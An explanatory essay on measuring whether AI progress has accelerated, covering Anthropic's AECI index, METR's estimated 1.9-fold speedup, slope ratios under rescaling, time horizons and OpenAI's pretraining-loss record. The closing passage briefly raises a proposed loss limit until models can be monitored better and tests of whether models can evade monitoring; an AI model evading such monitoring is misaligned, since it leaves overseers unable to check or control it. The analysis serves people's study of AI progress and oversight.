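According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, from internal and external benchmarks. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that the AECI contains more coding and agentic tasks, whereas progress in mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch's index. Some models score similarly on both. The reasoning model o1 scores about 142.5 on each, while o3 scores 147 on Epoch's and 149 on Anthropic's.

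### Two years of progress in one

METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* More broadly, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

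METR's estimate of 1.9 depends partly on three models that Anthropic had not released, so outsiders can't test them. The three finished training between July and October. Anthropic's estimate, in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, was about 1.7. According to Globaia, METR's is higher mainly because it includes newer unreleased models.

The shape of the fitted line matters too. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a sudden jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fit the data quite well. METR had argued only against a jump with no change of slope. The two fits imply similar progress over the past year but different progress over the next. METR's recent trend is 29 points a year, up from about 15. If dprkay's earlier slope was also 15, the current one would be about 25.

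Estimates of an earlier acceleration show how much the method can matter even without hidden models. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024. In a separate analysis, it compared reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, with other models. The best reasoning models had advanced by 14 points a year and the others by 6, a ratio of 2.3.

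A slope ratio can also mislead if growth in the earlier period was unusual. In a summary of the report (reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*), METR says it may have overstated the acceleration if it gave too little weight to reasons why Anthropic's early growth was unusually low. If a normal early rate had been 20 points a year instead of 15, the ratio would be about 1.45.

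### What a slope ratio needs

Suppose the score of a company's best model rises from 120 to 150 in two years, then to 180 in the next year. The slopes are 15 and 30 points a year, so their ratio is 2. Multiplying every score by 5 and subtracting 650 changes the slopes to 75 and 150, but their ratio is still 2. Like a gap-closed score, a slope ratio stays the same under any linear change of scale.

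An order-preserving change of scale can remove the measured doubling in slope. If the step from 150 to 180 represents r times as much improvement as the step from 120 to 150, the true slope ratio is 2r. With r = 0.5 there was no acceleration, and with r = 1.5 progress sped up threefold.

By the same reasoning, unevenness in the AECI scale could produce METR's result by itself only if a point gained since October 2025 is worth at most 53% of an earlier point (1/1.9), or 67% at the bottom of METR's interval. Less unevenness would change the size of the acceleration but not remove it.

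### Are the steps equal?

The best argument for the index is that, on any given benchmark, each extra point multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor everywhere on the scale. Defenders of the Rasch model make the same argument for school tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* adds that capabilities estimated this way grew linearly over time, although the method uses no information about dates or computing power. Such a straight line would be unlikely if the scale were badly distorted.

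Here too, an exponential scale would fit the answers as well as log-odds does, and it would turn the straight line into a steeply rising curve. The formula also assumes that one number describes each model. If companies train heavily for coding, and the newest and hardest benchmarks mostly test coding, models will gain points at the top of the scale without a matching gain in other abilities.

Companies pass through the same part of the scale at different times, which allows a partial test of whether the scale produces the apparent acceleration. Replying to METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, with roughly steady growth before and after each break. If points were too easy to gain around some score, both companies should have sped up when their models reached it.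 OpenAI's break came roughly between GPT-4o, at 127 on the AECI, and o1, at 142.5. Anthropic reached 140 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, months before its break. A single such range of scores therefore can't easily explain both breaks, although the data for each company are sparse and noisy.

### Checking against task length

Another test is to compare the index with METR's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so researchers count doublings. If every doubling corresponded to the same number of index points, the two measures would have equal slope ratios.

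Epoch AI reports a 40% acceleration in the time horizon from October 2024, compared with the 90% acceleration in the ECI from April 2024. If both figures are accurate, an ECI point corresponded to about a quarter fewer time-horizon doublings after the acceleration than before it (1.4/1.9 = 0.74).

Comparing individual models suggests the opposite. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. GPT-4 is older than GPT-4o and presumably scores no higher than GPT-4o's 127 points, so scores rose by at least 15 points over the 3.3 doublings from GPT-4 to o1, or 4.7 per doubling. They rose by only 7 points over the 2.2 doublings from o1 to GPT-5, or 3.4 per doubling. These are too few models to settle whether the steps are equal.

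Time-horizon estimates also become imprecise near the top of the test's range. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model could do some of the hardest tasks in the test. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration at the time might be a statistical artefact.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed how long people took on the tasks and found that doubling times never changed by as much as 10%, although a systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, but an error that grows with task difficulty would. For instance, if the people METR timed on harder tasks were more skilled,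 the longest horizons would be too short, and ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

Both measures rely on tasks with answers that are easy to check, and Epoch AI warns that other tasks may not have seen the same speedup. Even perfect agreement between the measures would not remove this weakness. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data on real work inside OpenAI. The length of task that AI completed there with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The 1.9 is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has sped up, but much weaker evidence about messier work.

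### What caused the break?

A slope ratio measures how much progress has accelerated but doesn't identify the cause. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the current speedup comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR doubts that they would have sustained it for so long.

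Nostalgebraist suggests a different cause. Anthropic may have begun to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. Nobody attributed OpenAI's break in 2024 to coding agents, which were not yet good enough to help.

A late switch to a better training method would raise the slope once, whereas help from AI should keep raising it as the models improve. METR mentions evidence that some growth rates have recently risen further, which would favour its own explanation. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't weigh the two explanations properly.

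### OpenAI's loss record

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the loss. A benchmark score can hit its maximum because the questions are too easy, but this can't happen with the loss.

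OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the losses of the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for this last model.

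In their METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

The earlier slope is so small that a modest error in it would change the ratio substantially. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi suggests that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change in how it splits text into tokens that came with GPT-4o. If the newer method produces 5% fewer tokens, the loss per token is about 5% higher, and GPT-3.5's 0.99 should be 1.04 for a fair comparison. The total fall before 2026 would then be 0.12 instead of about 0.07, and the ratio would drop from 7.1 to about 4. Thezvi also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's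 shape is a measurement artefact, but doubts it.

### A floor nobody knows

No model can predict text perfectly, because a writer could often have continued in several ways. The loss therefore has a floor above zero, and OpenAI says it does not know where the floor is for its data. A gap-closed score that measures progress towards the floor depends heavily on the value assumed for it. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 closes 23% of the gap if the floor is assumed to be 0, 47% if 0.5 and 79% if 0.7.

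A slope ratio can be calculated from the raw loss without knowing the floor, but there are good reasons to use the reducible loss, which is the part above the floor. Under the usual scaling laws, multiplying the size of a model and its training data by a fixed factor shrinks the reducible loss by a roughly fixed percentage. Each further increase by that factor lowers the raw loss by less, so the natural measure of progress is the fall in the logarithm of the reducible loss.

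Suppose the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9 in one period and to 1.7 in the next, which is equally long. The raw slope doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2. If the floor is 1.5, the reducible loss goes from 0.5 to 0.4 to 0.2, and the ratio of the two rates is

ln(0.4/0.2) / ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.693/0.223 = 3.1

If the floor is 1.0, the ratio is ln(0.9/0.7)/ln(1.0/0.9), or 2.4. The table adds some other choices.

| Measure | Fall in first period | Fall in second period | Slope ratio |
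|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.70 | 1.21 | 1.7 |
| Raw loss | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| Log of reducible loss, floor of 0 | 0.051 | 0.111 | 2.2 |
| Log of reducible loss, floor of 1.0 | 0.105 | 0.251 | 2.4 |
| Log of reducible loss, floor of 1.5 | 0.223 | 0.693 | 3.1 |
| Log of reducible loss, floor of 1.65 | 0.336 | 1.609 | 4.8 |

The ratio grows without limit as the floor approaches 1.7. Every measure in the table shows acceleration, but the size of the acceleration depends on the floor, which nobody has measured.

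OpenAI's data show the same pattern. In a rough illustration that matches METR's two slopes, the loss falls from 0.96 to 0.89 over 3.2 years and then to 0.77 over the next 0.77 years. The logarithm of the reducible loss falls about 8 times as fast after the break if the floor is 0, 9 times as fast if it is 0.5 and 13 times as fast if it is 0.7. An unknown floor is therefore no reason to doubt that the decline in loss sped up.

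It also doesn't show why progress accelerated. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. That differs from METR's view of Anthropic, but the two companies may have sped up for different reasons.

### When loss and capability disagree

A sevenfold acceleration in loss does not mean AI is improving seven times as fast. In Anthropic's response to OpenAI, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. The next table uses Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, as reported by the Chinese news site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

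| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss barely changed while the index rose by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores lower on the index than o1 or o3. The two measures rank the models differently, so no change of scale could convert one into the other.

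Their trends differ as well. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), OpenAI's loss broke from its trend in 2026 but the ECI did not, and METR hypothesises that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. TasteVal's two trends diverged although they came from the same runs, so a difference between two separate measures is not surprising.

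The choice between loss and an index matters because OpenAI proposes that companies agree not to go below a certain loss until they can monitor their models better. Such a limit depends only on how loss ranks models, so unequal steps and an unknown floor don't matter. But loss can misrank models by capability, and a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan would combine several checks, including capability indexes measured after all training and direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring.
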